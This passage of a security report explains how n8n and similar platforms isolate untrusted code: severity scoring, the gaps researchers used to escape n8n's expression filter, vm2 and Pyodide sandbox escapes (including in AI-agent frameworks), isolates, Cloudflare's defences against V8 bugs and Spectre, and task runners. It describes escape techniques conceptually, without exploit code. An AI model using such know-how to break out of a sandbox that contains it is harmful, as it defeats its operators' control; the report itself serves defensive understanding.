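The score combines impact, which measures the damage, with exploitability, which measures how easy the attack is. For full damage with unchanged scope, impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. A different formula for changed scope gives about 6.05. Exploitability for this kind of attack is

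8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × P

where P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, P is 0.62 with unchanged scope and 0.68 with changed scope. Exploitability is therefore 3.89 without an account, and 2.84 or 3.11 with one.

With unchanged scope, CVSS adds the two numbers and rounds up to one decimal place. The sum is 9.76 for an attack that needs no account, which becomes 9.8, and 8.71 for one that needs an account, which becomes 8.8. With changed scope, CVSS also multiplies the sum by 1.08 and limits the result to 10. An attack that needs no account then comes to 10.73, which is reduced to 10.0, and one that needs an account comes to 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9. Without the limit, the login requirement would lower the score by about 0.8, but with the limit it lowers the score by only 0.1.

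Sorting vulnerabilities by severity score can hide whether an attacker needs an account. Corgea lists CVE-2026-1470, which needs one, at 9.9 and CVE-2026-21858, an n8n flaw that doesn't, at 10.0, although the first is open to the firm's workflow authors and the second to anyone who can reach the server.

The scorer's judgement about scope can affect a severity score more than the login requirement does. GCVE shows two assessments of CVE-2025-68613 that differ only on scope. The one from n8n's advisory gives a score of 9.9 with changed scope, and NVD's gives 8.8 with unchanged scope. The higher score makes sense if n8n's expression evaluator is a sandbox and the n8n process lies outside it. NVD may have regarded them as one application, so that an attacker who took over n8n had not left it. These views resemble the two sides of the dispute about authors, and the choice between them moves the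 flaw from "high" to "critical".

Trust in users can also directly lower a flaw's severity rating. In 2026, Airflow fixed a flaw that let Dag authors run code in its web server by planting it in data that tasks pass to one another. Airflow rated the severity low because Dag authors "are already highly trusted", while Corgea lists the same flaw at 7.2, or "high". Airflow's rating suits a firm with a few experienced authors who could damage the system anyway, but 7.2 is probably closer for a firm whose authors include outside contractors.

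### Which of these flaws attackers have used

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws can show whether attackers exploit flaws that need an account. CISA added CVE-2025-68613 on 11 March 2026 and gave US federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. It was the first n8n flaw in the catalogue, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Similar flaws had not reached that stage. For CVE-2026-1470, CISA noted in January 2026 that a demonstration of the attack existed, and GCVE's record from November shows no catalogue entry. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25056* (2026) covers a flaw in the Merge node that let authors write files to the server. In February, CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw. CISA made both assessments within about a day of publication, so they show little about what happened later. An employee's attack on their own firm's server may also never become public.

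The catalogue entry for the expression flaw, CVE-2025-68613, does not establish that attackers had accounts. Baines, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, argues in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that they probably didn't need them. CVE-2026-21858 lets an attacker bypass n8n's login, and a public demonstration combines it with the expression flaw to run code on the server without an account. The combination works on versions released from October 2024 to November 2025.

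VulnCheck had seen attackers use the login bypass against its decoy servers and had listed it as exploited on 9 January, two months before CISA listed the expression flaw. Reports had linked attacks on the expression flaw to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group that was scanning for many vulnerabilities at once. Baines doubts that a group scanning at that scale would have valid accounts on all the servers it tried.

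This inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. VulnCheck saw attacks with the bypass and others reported attacks on the expression flaw, but Baines does not cite a recorded attack that used both. A group with many stolen passwords could also try them automatically. VulnCheck sells its own catalogue as a fuller alternative to CISA's, so it benefits from the conclusion that CISA missed something.

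Still, the argument gives administrators a good reason to fix a flaw promptly even when exploiting it requires an account. In March 2026, VulnCheck's scans found more than 14,000 n8n servers on the internet still vulnerable to CVE-2025-68613, about three months after n8n fixed it. That flaw's severity score is based on the attacker having to log in first, but a stranger could skip that step on any of those servers that also had the login bypass.

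## Filtering code inside the host's own interpreter

CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that VulnCheck found on those 14,000 servers, was a gap in a language-level filter. Such a filter inspects or rewrites code before the host's own interpreter runs it, so the code doesn't need a separate process or engine. n8n's older expression engine works this way, but n8n now calls it the legacy engine and plans to remove it.

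### How n8n filters an expression

Suppose a workflow's author types `{{ $json.email }}` into a field to read the email address from the current record. Two security researchers have described what the engine does next: Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, and Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*. The steps are roughly these:

1. The engine prepares substitutes for dangerous global objects, which are objects that JavaScript code can use anywhere by name. One of them is `process`, through which code in Node.js can read environment variables and get at the operating system. The substitute contains only a few facts, such as the platform. The engine leaves harmless objects such as `Math` in place and removes the functions that load modules or run text as code.
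2. It searches the text for one especially dangerous property name and rejects the expression if that name follows a dot. This expression doesn't contain it.
3. It parses the text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code fit together. Here the tree describes a property access, with `$json` as the object and `email` as the property.
4. It rewrites the tree. `$json` becomes a lookup in the data that n8n has prepared for the expression, so a name that an author types should never lead to one of the server's real global objects.
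5. It compares property names with a list of forbidden ones. `email` is not on the list. If the code will work out a name only as it runs, the engine inserts a check that runs at that point.
6. It turns the tree back into JavaScript and runs it in the server's own process, which returns the email address.

Once the rewritten code is running, nothing outside it limits what it can do. It has the authority of the whole n8n process.

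### Why one gap is enough

JavaScript has many ways to get from one object to another. Most values link to the objects they came from, and code that follows these links can reach a function that turns text into new code. That new code never passes through the filter. Substituting `process` doesn't stop it, because this only changes what the name refers to. Node.js still needs the real object and keeps it in the same memory, so code that reaches it by another route can use it just as n8n does.

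The kernel's task is easier, because it checks a request to open a file the same way however the code was written. The filter checks mostly the program's text, before the program runs. The filter's developers need to know every construct and built-in function that could lead to a forbidden object, alone or in combination, because an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

The engine's run-time checks help with names that the code computes, but they are also JavaScript functions, in memory that the expression may be able to reach. Two flaws that n8n disclosed on the same day in September 2026 let expressions defeat the filter because it shared memory with the code it was filtering. Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026), a copy of the official record for CVE-2026-86076, describes an expression that could replace the engine's checking function with its own. According to Lutra Security, the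 other flaw, CVE-2026-86083, let an expression alter a built-in function that the engine used to write out the rewritten code, and the engine would then write the attacker's code into later expressions.

### How researchers got past the filter

Most published gaps involve syntax the filter did not handle, properties that code reached through a function call instead of by name, or interpreter features added after the filter was written.

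The most common flaw in n8n's expression engine is syntax that the filter doesn't handle. In JavaScript, `this` refers to the object a function belongs to, and in some functions it gives access to the real global objects. In *n8n RCE(s)*, fatihhcelik explains that the fix for CVE-2025-68613 made the engine give certain functions an empty object in place of `this`. Nehorai found CVE-2026-1470, which depended on JavaScript's old `with` statement. This statement changes what names refer to, and JavaScript's documentation discourages it, but the engine's parser still accepted it. The filter treated a name as a harmless variable, but at run time the name referred to a forbidden property.

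In CVE-2026-25049, the flaw Cohen found, the filter handled property names written after a dot, as text in brackets, or as a variable in brackets, but ignored names written in JavaScript's other notation for text. Cohen also found that the step that replaces `this` covered functions written in the traditional notation but not arrow functions, which use a shorter one. Cohen's company, Pillar Security, reported this on 21 December 2025, and n8n deployed a fix two days later.

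The researchers got past the fix within a day. JavaScript has built-in functions that take an object and a property name and change that property. The filter checked names only where code accessed a property directly, so it missed names passed to these functions as text. n8n had fixed one notation but not the underlying problem, which was its assumption that dangerous code would always look like a property access. Cohen says the next fix, in version 2.4.0, dealt with the root cause.

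Cohen advised operators to install 2.4.0 or later, but 2.4.0 was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-1470, and n8n's *Security Advisory* lists 2.4.5 as the first safe release in the 2.4 series for Cohen's flaw as well. An operator who followed the advice might have installed a version that was still vulnerable.

Both classes appeared again in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Security Joes was looking for a way around n8n's February fix for CVE-2026-27577, a flaw that had let the real `process` object past the rewriting step. The company found that this step did not rewrite names in the shortest form of arrow function, so such a name could again lead to a real global object. It then used a function call to reach a forbidden property. The attack needed both gaps, and according to Security Joes, n8n's tests covered neither. The Hacker News compared the source code before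 and after the fix and confirmed the arrow-function gap but not the whole attack.

The flaw Cohen reported in December had also involved arrow functions, but in a different step of the filter. Each step has to handle every kind of syntax separately, so developers can fix how one step handles arrow functions and leave another step vulnerable to them.

The table lists the six flaws. Each requires an account that can create or change workflows and lets an attacker run commands with n8n's privileges.

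| Made public | Flaw | Score | Fixed in | Class of gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | 9.9 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | Unhandled syntax (`this` in certain functions) | GCVE |
| 27 January 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | 9.9 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.1 | Unhandled syntax (a deprecated statement) | Nehorai |
| 4 February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | 9.4 | 1.123.17, 2.4.5, 2.5.2 | Unhandled syntax, then a property reached by a function call | n8n, Lutra Security |
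| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | Unhandled syntax (a global name left unrewritten) | Lutra Security |
| 8 July 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | 8.9 | 1.123.64, 2.29.8, 2.30.1 | Faulty check on computed property names | INCIBE |
| 22 July 2026 | GHSA-gv7g-jm28-cr3m | 8.7 | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 | Unhandled syntax and a property reached by a function call | The Hacker News |

The last four scores use CVSS 4.0, a newer version of the scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. Cohen gave CVE-2026-25049 the maximum of 10.0 under version 3.1. The July flaw at the bottom of the table had no CVE number at first, but Rapid7 now lists it as *CVE-2026-72765*.

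More gaps followed in September. Lutra Security's *n8n before 2.36.2 Expression Sandbox Bypass via SpreadElement* (2026) lists four more places in JavaScript's syntax where the rewriting step missed a name. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85169* describes a gap in a helper function that n8n provided to expressions. The function accepted a name from the caller and could return a reference to one of the server's own objects. Helpers run with the host's authority, so developers also have to examine any they add to a sandbox.

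### Who can send text to the filter

An attacker doesn't always need a workflow author's account. In February 2026, n8n fixed a flaw in the nodes that display web forms. GCVE's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026) explains that if a workflow inserted a visitor's answer into a later form field, n8n could evaluate the answer as an expression. This let a stranger evaluate expressions that the filter allowed and, combined with a gap in the filter, could let them run commands on the server.

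Cohen's team also tested its attack on n8n's cloud service, where many customers share infrastructure. The attack got past the filter, which was the barrier closest to the customers' code, and the team ran commands and found internal services, including one that manages secrets. Cohen concludes that one malicious customer could potentially have reached everyone else's data. Cohen doesn't report that the team read another customer's data, and mentions further barriers, such as restricted access tokens and a process without administrator rights.

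### The Python filter

n8n also filters Python in the Code node, although that code runs in a task runner instead of the main process. The filter parses the code into a syntax tree, refuses all imports by default and removes 22 built-in names, including the function that opens files. Nehorai found a way past it, CVE-2026-0863, with a score of 8.5. Since version 3.10, Python has attached more information to certain errors, and code could use that information to get hold of objects the filter was withholding. Nehorai offers this as an example of how changes to a language undermine a filter. But Python 3.10 came out in 2021, before n8n introduced this filter, so the developers had overlooked an existing feature. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2. About a month later, NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* recorded another, with a score of 7.1. This time the filter had not sufficiently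 restricted some built-in objects, and an attacker could read files or run code. The fixes are in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1. With the default task runner the attacker could take over the n8n host, while a runner in its own container exposed mainly the other tasks on that runner.

### vm2, a library that tried to do this for everyone

vm2 is a library that lets any Node.js application run untrusted JavaScript inside its own process. It starts from a module in Node.js that gives code a separate set of global objects. When an object passes between the application and the sandbox, vm2 substitutes a proxy, a stand-in that intercepts operations on the real object. A proxy acts when the code uses the object, so the notation matters much less than it does in n8n's filter.

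This works only if every outside object arrives as a proxy. That became impossible to guarantee, according to vm2's main contributor, quoted in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023). Node.js itself intercepts some calls from the sandbox and passes along objects before vm2 can wrap them. vm2's developers could not fix this without giving up the Node.js module they had built the library on.

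In July 2023, GitHub published advisories for two more escapes from vm2. The maintainers said they had no fix and planned none, and they ended the project. More than 200,000 projects on GitHub used the library at the time. Simek, who created it, recommended a replacement that runs code in an isolate. Vonblankenburg counted eight GitHub advisories in the final year, seven of them within four months, and none in the eight years before. Researchers had probably started to look more closely, since it seems unlikely that the library suddenly became worse. If so, the earlier lack of advisories was little evidence that it was safe.

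vm2 is now active again. As late as June 2025, its page on npm, the main directory of JavaScript packages, warned that it had critical security problems and that nobody should use it in production. Simek resumed work in late October 2025 with version 3.10. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* noted that Simek had once blamed the growing complexity of Node.js for the project's end and gave no reason for returning to it. A critical flaw followed in January 2026.

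By 24 November 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* listed about 45 flaws for that year, the latest fixed in version 3.12.1. This number overstates the danger to a typical user, because some of the flaws only let code run too long or use too much memory, and many apply only if the application lets the sandbox load particular Node.js modules. A proxy can stop sandboxed code from changing such a module, but the module's functions still run with the host's authority. For example, allowing the encryption module let sandboxed code load its own program file into the host process.

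Other entries include two escapes that worked on Node.js 26 with vm2's default settings. Both depended on how that version's JavaScript engine handles promises, which are objects that represent future results. They are clearer examples than the Python flaw of how a change in the interpreter can defeat an existing filter. Several other entries describe ways around earlier fixes. One reporter pointed out that at least four previous reports had used the same technique and that the developers had never blocked it. Like n8n's first fix for Cohen's flaw, those repairs had stopped particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

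The maintainers of the vm2 library say in its README that they expect researchers to find new escapes, and they tell users not to make vm2 their only line of defence. They consider it suitable for code from fairly trusted sources, such as plug-ins by vetted authors, when the application also restricts network and file access. For code that anybody can submit, they urge users to choose stronger isolation.

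### Why developers still use filters

Speed is one reason to filter code inside the host's own interpreter. CodSpeed's *feat(core): Scale expression isolate pool to 0 after inactivity*, a report on a proposed change to n8n from April 2026, contains benchmarks of the legacy engine and the isolate engine that has since replaced it on the server. Reading one property from a small record took 1.4 milliseconds with the legacy engine and 1.9 with the isolate. Transforming a list of 10,000 items took 2.4 milliseconds with the legacy engine and about 507 with the isolate, roughly 200 times as long.

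The difference comes mostly from the size of the list. With 100 items the isolate took 5.7 milliseconds, so each item seems to add about 0.05 milliseconds. A filtered expression can read data directly from n8n's memory, whereas an isolate has its own memory, so the data must be transferred into it. The benchmarks measure simulated processor time on a version that predates n8n making the isolate the default, so they don't show how long users wait today. But they suggest that a workflow that reads a few fields would run almost as fast in an isolate as with the filter, while one that processes long lists inside an expression may become noticeably slower.

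Direct access to data also simplifies the programmer's work. Filtered code can call the host's functions and get results immediately. With a separate process, the host has to convert the data into a form it can send, and the code has to wait for a reply. vm2's maintainers give this close connection to the application as one of the main reasons to choose their library.

A filter can also be useful in front of a stronger boundary, even if it doesn't catch every hostile expression. According to Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*, n8n's replacement engine still uses the library that parses and rewrites expressions. Hostile expressions that the filter catches never reach the isolate. The filter also gives honest authors an error message when they try something the platform doesn't permit.

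n8n has recently added a more promising kind of filter, which starts from what it permits instead of what it forbids. From version 2.43.0, an operator can let n8n evaluate simple expressions directly, without a sandbox. n8n does this only for a fixed set of operations, such as reading `{{ $json.email }}` or comparing two values, and sends everything else to the configured engine. If the developers forget an unusual piece of syntax, the expression merely takes the slower route. A mistake in one of the permitted operations could still be dangerous, but the developers have only a short list to examine. The feature is off by default. It would suit the many expressions that do nothing except fetch a field, though it can't replace a sandbox for authors who need real JavaScript.

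### What the filter does for the example firm

If the example firm's platform is n8n with the legacy engine, the filter will stop an author from running pasted code that tries to open a file. It will probably also stop an attacker who has stolen an author's password but knows only escapes that the filter already blocks. An attacker who knows an escape it doesn't block can run code in the n8n process, which can decrypt the payroll credential.

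The firm could keep the known gaps closed by upgrading promptly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, this would have taken at least five upgrades, because one release in each series fixed both CVE-2026-1470 and CVE-2026-25049. If the firm had still been on version 1 in July, it would have found no fixed release for that series in the advisory for the last flaw in the table. Upgrading also doesn't protect against a gap that an attacker finds first. With forty authors, the firm would find it difficult to follow n8n's interim advice to rely on fully trusted ones.

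Changing the server's engine doesn't protect the administrators' browsers, because CVE-2026-86076 also affected the preview in the editor. The firm should change the editor's engine as well, which takes one setting.

A filter would be an even weaker choice for the support agent's Python. Customers can influence the script, so it is similar to code from anonymous users, for which vm2's maintainers recommend stronger isolation. If the firm ran the script in the agent's own process and relied on a list of forbidden names, a customer who got past the list would have the agent's access to the invoice database.

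## Running code in a separate interpreter

A filter has to block every route to a dangerous object because the object is in the same memory as the untrusted code. Developers can avoid this problem by running the code in a separate interpreter with its own heap, the part of memory where a program keeps its objects.

JavaScript code can use an object only if it can reach it through references, and references don't cross from one heap to another. A new heap contains the language's built-in objects, such as `Math`, but not `process`, which Node.js adds only to its own heap. The host, the program that started the interpreter, controls which data is copied in and which of the host's functions the code can call.

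A separate heap makes many of the tricks that defeated n8n's filter much less useful. Those tricks often worked by reaching a function that turns text into new code. Code in a separate heap can call that function too, but the new code runs in the same separate heap and has no more authority than the code that created it. The developers therefore don't have to anticipate every piece of syntax. They still have to be careful about what they pass into the heap, and they depend on the interpreter to keep the heaps apart.

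### An expression in an isolate

V8 is Google's JavaScript engine, used in both Chrome and Node.js. One process can contain many V8 isolates. n8n creates them with isolated-vm, a library that gives Node.js programs access to isolates. The resulting engine is named `vm` in n8n's settings, but it is unrelated to the vm2 library and to virtual machines.

Suppose an expression reads `{{ $json.user.email }}`. Going by the package description on Socket and n8n's documentation, the engine handles it roughly like this:

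1. n8n takes an isolate, usually when the workflow's run starts. By default, it keeps one ready.
2. The isolate contains n8n's helper functions and a stand-in for `$json` that holds no data yet.
3. n8n parses and rewrites the expression in the host process, as the filter did, and passes the resulting code to the isolate.
4. The code reads `user`. The stand-in calls a host function through the bridge, the part of the engine that connects the two heaps. The host returns the names of the fields in `user` without their values.
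5. The code reads `email`. The stand-in calls the host again and gets a copy of the address.
6. The isolate returns the result to n8n.

Fetching data on demand saves time when an expression uses only one field from a large record. It probably explains why the isolate was so slow with a list of 10,000 items, since each item requires its own call across the bridge.

By default, n8n stops an evaluation after 5 seconds and limits each sandbox to 128 MiB of memory. These limits mainly keep one bad expression from tying up the server. If an expression uses too much memory in an isolate, later expressions in the same run that need the engine also fail. Neither limit applies to the legacy engine.

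CVE-2026-86083, the September flaw that let an expression alter a built-in function, does not affect the isolate engine, according to Lutra Security. An isolate has a separate heap with its own copy of the built-in functions, so an expression that alters one does not change the host's copy.

### What the bridge lets through

The bridge can undo this separation if it gives the isolated code a reference to a host object. In n8n's isolate engine, an author could get a reference to one of the host's built-in objects by misusing the way expressions read list items. The author could then alter that object for the main n8n process and disrupt the service. The advisory, which Corgea reproduces, reports no way to run commands through this flaw, so the flaw was much less serious than the gaps in the filter.

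n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1. Until then, the advisory suggested turning off the isolate engine if an alternative was available. That would have been a poor trade on version 2, because 2.31.5 and 2.32.1 also fixed a gap in the legacy engine that let authors run commands. An operator who switched back before upgrading would have swapped a possible outage for a possible takeover.

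The isolated-vm library has a similar weakness. It gives the host objects that refer to things in another heap. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* includes a 2021 entry about how easily a developer could expose the host's permissions by passing one of these objects to an isolate. The library's README now includes an instruction never to let untrusted code have these objects.

Cloudflare's *Security model* describes a safer way to design what crosses the bridge. Cloudflare's Workers service runs customers' code on the company's worldwide network. That code can't open files, but the document considers how Cloudflare could allow it to. The host would pass in an object that represents one directory, with functions for opening files and subdirectories but none for moving up to the parent directory. The code could then open only files within that directory, and Cloudflare would not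 need a list of forbidden files.

### WebAssembly and the editor

WebAssembly is a binary format into which compilers can translate programs written in languages such as C or Rust. Browsers and Node.js can both run it. A program in this format is a module, and it runs as follows:

1. The module comes with a list of imports, the outside functions that it needs.
2. The host supplies a function for each import.
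3. The WebAssembly runtime gives the module a linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero.
4. Whenever the module reads or writes memory, the runtime checks that the number lies within the row. A module with 65,536 bytes can use the numbers 0 to 65,535, and a larger number stops it with an error. No number refers to the host's memory.
5. To do anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file, the module has to call an import.

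A module without imports can therefore calculate but cannot open a file or contact another machine.

JavaScript and Python don't compile to WebAssembly as easily as Rust does. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* explains that they need a full interpreter because their programs can create new code while they run. Developers therefore compile the interpreter to WebAssembly and run the script inside it.

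n8n does this with QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, to isolate expressions in the browser from the rest of the editor page. QuickJS has been available there since version 2.41.0, with the same time and memory limits, but operators have to select it in the editor's own setting, which is separate from the server's. An operator who has written their own content security policy, the rules on what code a page may run, also has to allow WebAssembly in it. n8n does not support QuickJS on the server.

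### How Pyodide reached the host

Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, is harder to isolate than QuickJS because Python programs expect an operating system. Emscripten, the compiler behind Pyodide, therefore adds JavaScript that imitates one. For example, when a Python program opens a file, that file may exist only in memory. But by default Emscripten also includes functions that run a string as JavaScript in the host.

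Tokarev and Pearl (2026), of the security company Cyera, escaped the sandbox in all seven of the Pyodide-based products they examined. They presented the work, *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, at the DEF CON 34 conference in August. The products had blocked particular Python modules or functions to keep scripts away from the host, but not Python's standard way of calling compiled C functions, through which a script could reach Emscripten's functions.

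The design error was to filter the Python code at the language level while leaving a connection to the host underneath the filter. WebAssembly's memory limits still worked, but they don't restrict functions that the host makes available.

In n8n, the flaw was CVE-2025-68668, with a severity score of 9.9. The Hacker News reported that it let anyone who could create or change workflows run commands with n8n's privileges, and that it affected versions from 1.0.0 until it was fixed in 2.0.0. n8n had already tried to sandbox Pyodide in version 1.91.0, released in April 2025, according to a copy of its changelog on the package site Yarn.

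The developers of the seven products responded differently.

| Product | Purpose | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow automation | 9.9 | Moved Python to separate runners |
| Terrarium | Running users' or models' code | 9.3 | Archived the project without fixing this flaw |
| Grist | Spreadsheets | 9.1 | Moved Pyodide from Node.js to Deno |
| smolagents | AI agents | 8.3 | Removed the Pyodide option |
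| langchain-sandbox | AI agents | None | Archived the project |
| stlite | Desktop and web apps | None | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | None | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |

These seven don't show how common the problem is among products that use Pyodide. After the first two discoveries, the researchers looked for other products with the same design, and did not test every candidate they found.

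The damage an escape can do depends on the host. Node.js normally lets any code in its process open files and start programs. According to Grist's advisory, as quoted in Vulners' *CVE-2026-24002 pyodide sandbox option is insecure*, "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox". Deno, another program for running JavaScript, requires the operator to grant such permissions separately, which helps only if the operator grants few of them. smolagents let Deno start other programs because its agents needed tools, so escaped code could start them too. Grist's new setup gave Deno access to environment variables, including any secrets in them. In langchain-sandbox, one route to running commands bypassed Deno's permission setting.

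Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing the C interface when scripts don't need it, and leaving the dangerous Emscripten functions out of the compiled file. They also advise using an allowlist of modules instead of a blocklist. But they regard all restrictions within Python as additional controls, and recommend running untrusted code in a separate process or container with few permissions.

n8n's task runners follow that last piece of advice. They had been optional for Python since version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describes another escape from the new Python sandbox, made public in June, but there the attacker's code ended up in the task runner's container instead of the n8n process.

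### When the engine has a bug

An isolate depends on V8 to keep the heaps apart, and on the library that connects V8 to the application. In 2026, a critical flaw in one such library, isolated-vm, let code in an isolate corrupt memory outside it. GajShield, a network-security company, describes how an attacker could use this to run code in the host process. The flaw affected versions up to 7.0.0, and the developer fixed it in 6.2.0 and 7.0.1.

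Many products share this risk. Endor Labs, which analyses open-source software for security problems, lists n8n's task runners, the automation platform Activepieces and the agent framework Mastra among the products that use the library. n8n's isolate engine for expressions also uses the library, but that alone doesn't prove that an expression could have triggered the flaw.

isolated-vm is also in maintenance mode. Its developer would like to split it into several processes for stability and security, but has no time or plans to do so. Its isolates share a process with the host, so vm2's README is misleading when it lists isolated-vm among alternatives with "true process or hardware-level isolation".

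### Thousands of customers on one machine

Cloudflare relies on isolates for a harder task than n8n's, because anyone can sign up for Workers and submit code. It keeps thousands of customers' programs active on each machine, and many run for less than a millisecond at a time. Cloudflare estimates that giving each program its own process could easily use ten times as much processor time.

Cloudflare therefore surrounds the shared isolates with other protections. The process that contains them can't open files or network connections, and has to send each request through another process on the same machine, which checks that the destination is permitted. Cloudflare also runs several copies of the whole system on each machine and groups customers by how much it trusts them, so free accounts never share a process with large corporate customers. An attacker who escapes from an isolate would reach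 other customers' data in the same process but still have another boundary to cross.

Cloudflare also installs V8 security fixes within 24 hours. Speed matters because V8 is open source, so attackers can study a fix as soon as Google publishes it, while systems elsewhere are still vulnerable. A self-hosted n8n server will usually take longer to get a fix, because its operator has to wait for a new release that includes it.

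Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* describes two more protections against V8 bugs. One uses a processor feature that marks areas of memory with numbered keys and blocks access by code without the right key. About 12 keys are available, and Cloudflare at first gave each isolate one at random. If a bug let one isolate try to read another's heap, the processor would block the attempt 11 times out of 12, or about 92% of the time, because the two isolates would have different keys. Cloudflare would then stop the script and investigate.

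The other protection, a V8 feature, resembles WebAssembly's linear memory. Instead of full memory addresses, the heap contains 32-bit offsets from a fixed starting point, which can reach only a 4 GiB area. An attacker who corrupts one of these offsets still can't point it at another customer's heap.

Lists are an exception, because an attacker might corrupt the position of an item. A position can be as high as about 4 billion, and each item can take up 8 bytes, so the attacker might reach memory up to 32 GiB away. Cloudflare places the isolates' 8 GiB areas side by side and assigns the keys in rotation. With 12 keys, 88 GiB would separate two areas with the same key, beyond the attacker's reach. This raises the protection from 92% to 100% for this kind of bug. It doesn't help if the attacker can run machine code, because that code could switch the keys off.

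### Reading memory by measuring time

Code can sometimes learn what is in another isolate's memory even when V8 has no bug. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but some of the data it used remains in its cache, a small store of recently used memory. A program can detect this because cached data is faster to read. Attacks that use this timing difference are known as Spectre, and they need an accurate clock to measure it.

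Cloudflare therefore stops the clock for a Worker while its code is calculating. It also doesn't allow a Worker to run several threads, since one thread could act as a timer by counting while another worked. An attacker can still use a clock on another machine, but network delays make it less accurate. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) describes a defense against attacks in progress, which looks for unusual patterns in how Workers use the processor and moves suspicious Workers into separate processes. A false alarm only adds a little overhead to an honest customer's code.

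In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen report research from 2024 and early 2025 in which Cloudflare's own team carried out a remote timing attack that worked in production. Cloudflare's *Security model*, which states that the company had not managed this, is now out of date on that point. The team put a secret in one Worker and read it from another at up to 12 bits per second, with more than 99% accuracy. That is 360 times as fast as an earlier attack, which read 120 bits per hour. At 12 bits per second, an attacker who had already located a 256-bit key could read it in about 21 seconds.

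The detection system missed the attack partly because it moved a Worker only after its current run had ended, and a run could last for hours. Network traffic from the remote clock also made the attack look like ordinary activity. Cloudflare has since changed the system to handle long runs. In September 2025, it deployed the memory keys, which block the direct reads between isolates that the attack used. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack against customers in the previous three years.

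Separate processes would make a Spectre attack harder, but Cloudflare's 2021 post says no complete defence is known, even for virtual machines. Few firms could reproduce what Cloudflare has done to make shared isolates reasonably safe for untrusted code. Cloudflare controls every machine, can change V8 and has specialists who attack its service.

### What changes for the example firm

On version 2 of n8n, the firm gets the isolate engine by upgrading to 2.35.0 or later, unless somebody has set the engine to `legacy`. On version 1, it needs 1.123.73. If the firm uses queue mode, it should check the setting on the workers too, because they also evaluate expressions. An attacker with an author's stolen password would then have to find a flaw in the bridge or the engine, not just a gap in the filter, to get from an expression to the payroll credential.

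That is probably enough protection against mistakes and against attackers who rely on published escapes, if the firm upgrades promptly. Google regularly pays five-figure rewards for reports of V8 escapes, so an attacker with an unpublished one may prefer to use it on a more valuable target. But the firm's isolates run in a process that can decrypt every stored credential and open network connections, whereas Cloudflare's run in one that can do very little. If an attacker did escape, nothing else would protect the payroll system.

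A stronger boundary is justified when strangers can submit code, or when an attacker would spend heavily to get what the host holds. A firm that hosts workflows for other companies should not run rival customers' code in one process unless it can do most of what Cloudflare does. The example firm has no tenants, but its payroll data might attract a well-funded attacker.

The isolate engine also covers only expressions. Code nodes run in the task runner, and the attacker could still use the SSH node to log in to the firm's servers.

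The firm could run the support agent's scripts in Pyodide. If Pyodide runs in the process that holds the password for the invoice database, a script that escapes Pyodide could use that password, so the firm should run Pyodide in a separate process that has only the two invoices the script needs to compare.

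## Separate processes, containers and operating-system rules

Untrusted code running in a separate process cannot directly access the host's objects, but it can still access the host's files if both processes have the same user ID. This matters for n8n's task runner, which operators can run either under the server's account or in a separate container.

### A runner with the server's user ID

In internal mode, the runner has the same user and group IDs as the server, so code that gets past the restrictions inside the runner, such as the Python filter, has the same access to the stored credentials as n8n. The code might, for example, find the encryption key in n8n's environment variables. Linux makes these available under `/proc`, a directory with information about running processes, and usually lets a process with the same user ID read them. n8n considers internal mode reasonable only for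 isolated instances whose data is all trusted or mock.

The separate process is more useful against accidents. According to n8n's *Task runners*, the runner stops a task after 60 seconds by default and restarts. It also restarts if it fails to send n8n a regular signal that it is working. An author's endless loop therefore holds up the runner for a minute but doesn't freeze the server. Before version 3.0, the default limit was five minutes.

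### How a Code node gets its result

Three parts of n8n take part when a workflow runs a Code node. The node is the requester, the runner executes the code, and a broker inside the n8n process connects them:

1. The runner opens a connection to the broker and identifies itself with a token.
2. The workflow reaches the Code node, which sends the broker a task request.
3. A runner with spare capacity accepts the task. If none does so within 60 seconds, the request fails.
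4. The runner executes the code and returns the result to the node through the broker.

The runner needs only this connection, so an isolation boundary can separate it from n8n. In external mode, the operator puts the runner in a sidecar, a second container that runs alongside n8n. A program called the launcher starts a JavaScript or Python runner there when work arrives and shuts it down after 15 idle seconds. The launcher passes the runner only the environment variables on an approved list. In queue mode, each worker needs its own sidecar.

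External mode also makes the broker easier to reach. By default the broker accepts connections only from its own machine, but an operator who uses separate containers may have to open it to other addresses. Someone who obtained the shared token could then presumably register their own runner and receive authors' code and data. The operator should use a long random token and keep the broker's port closed to the rest of the network.

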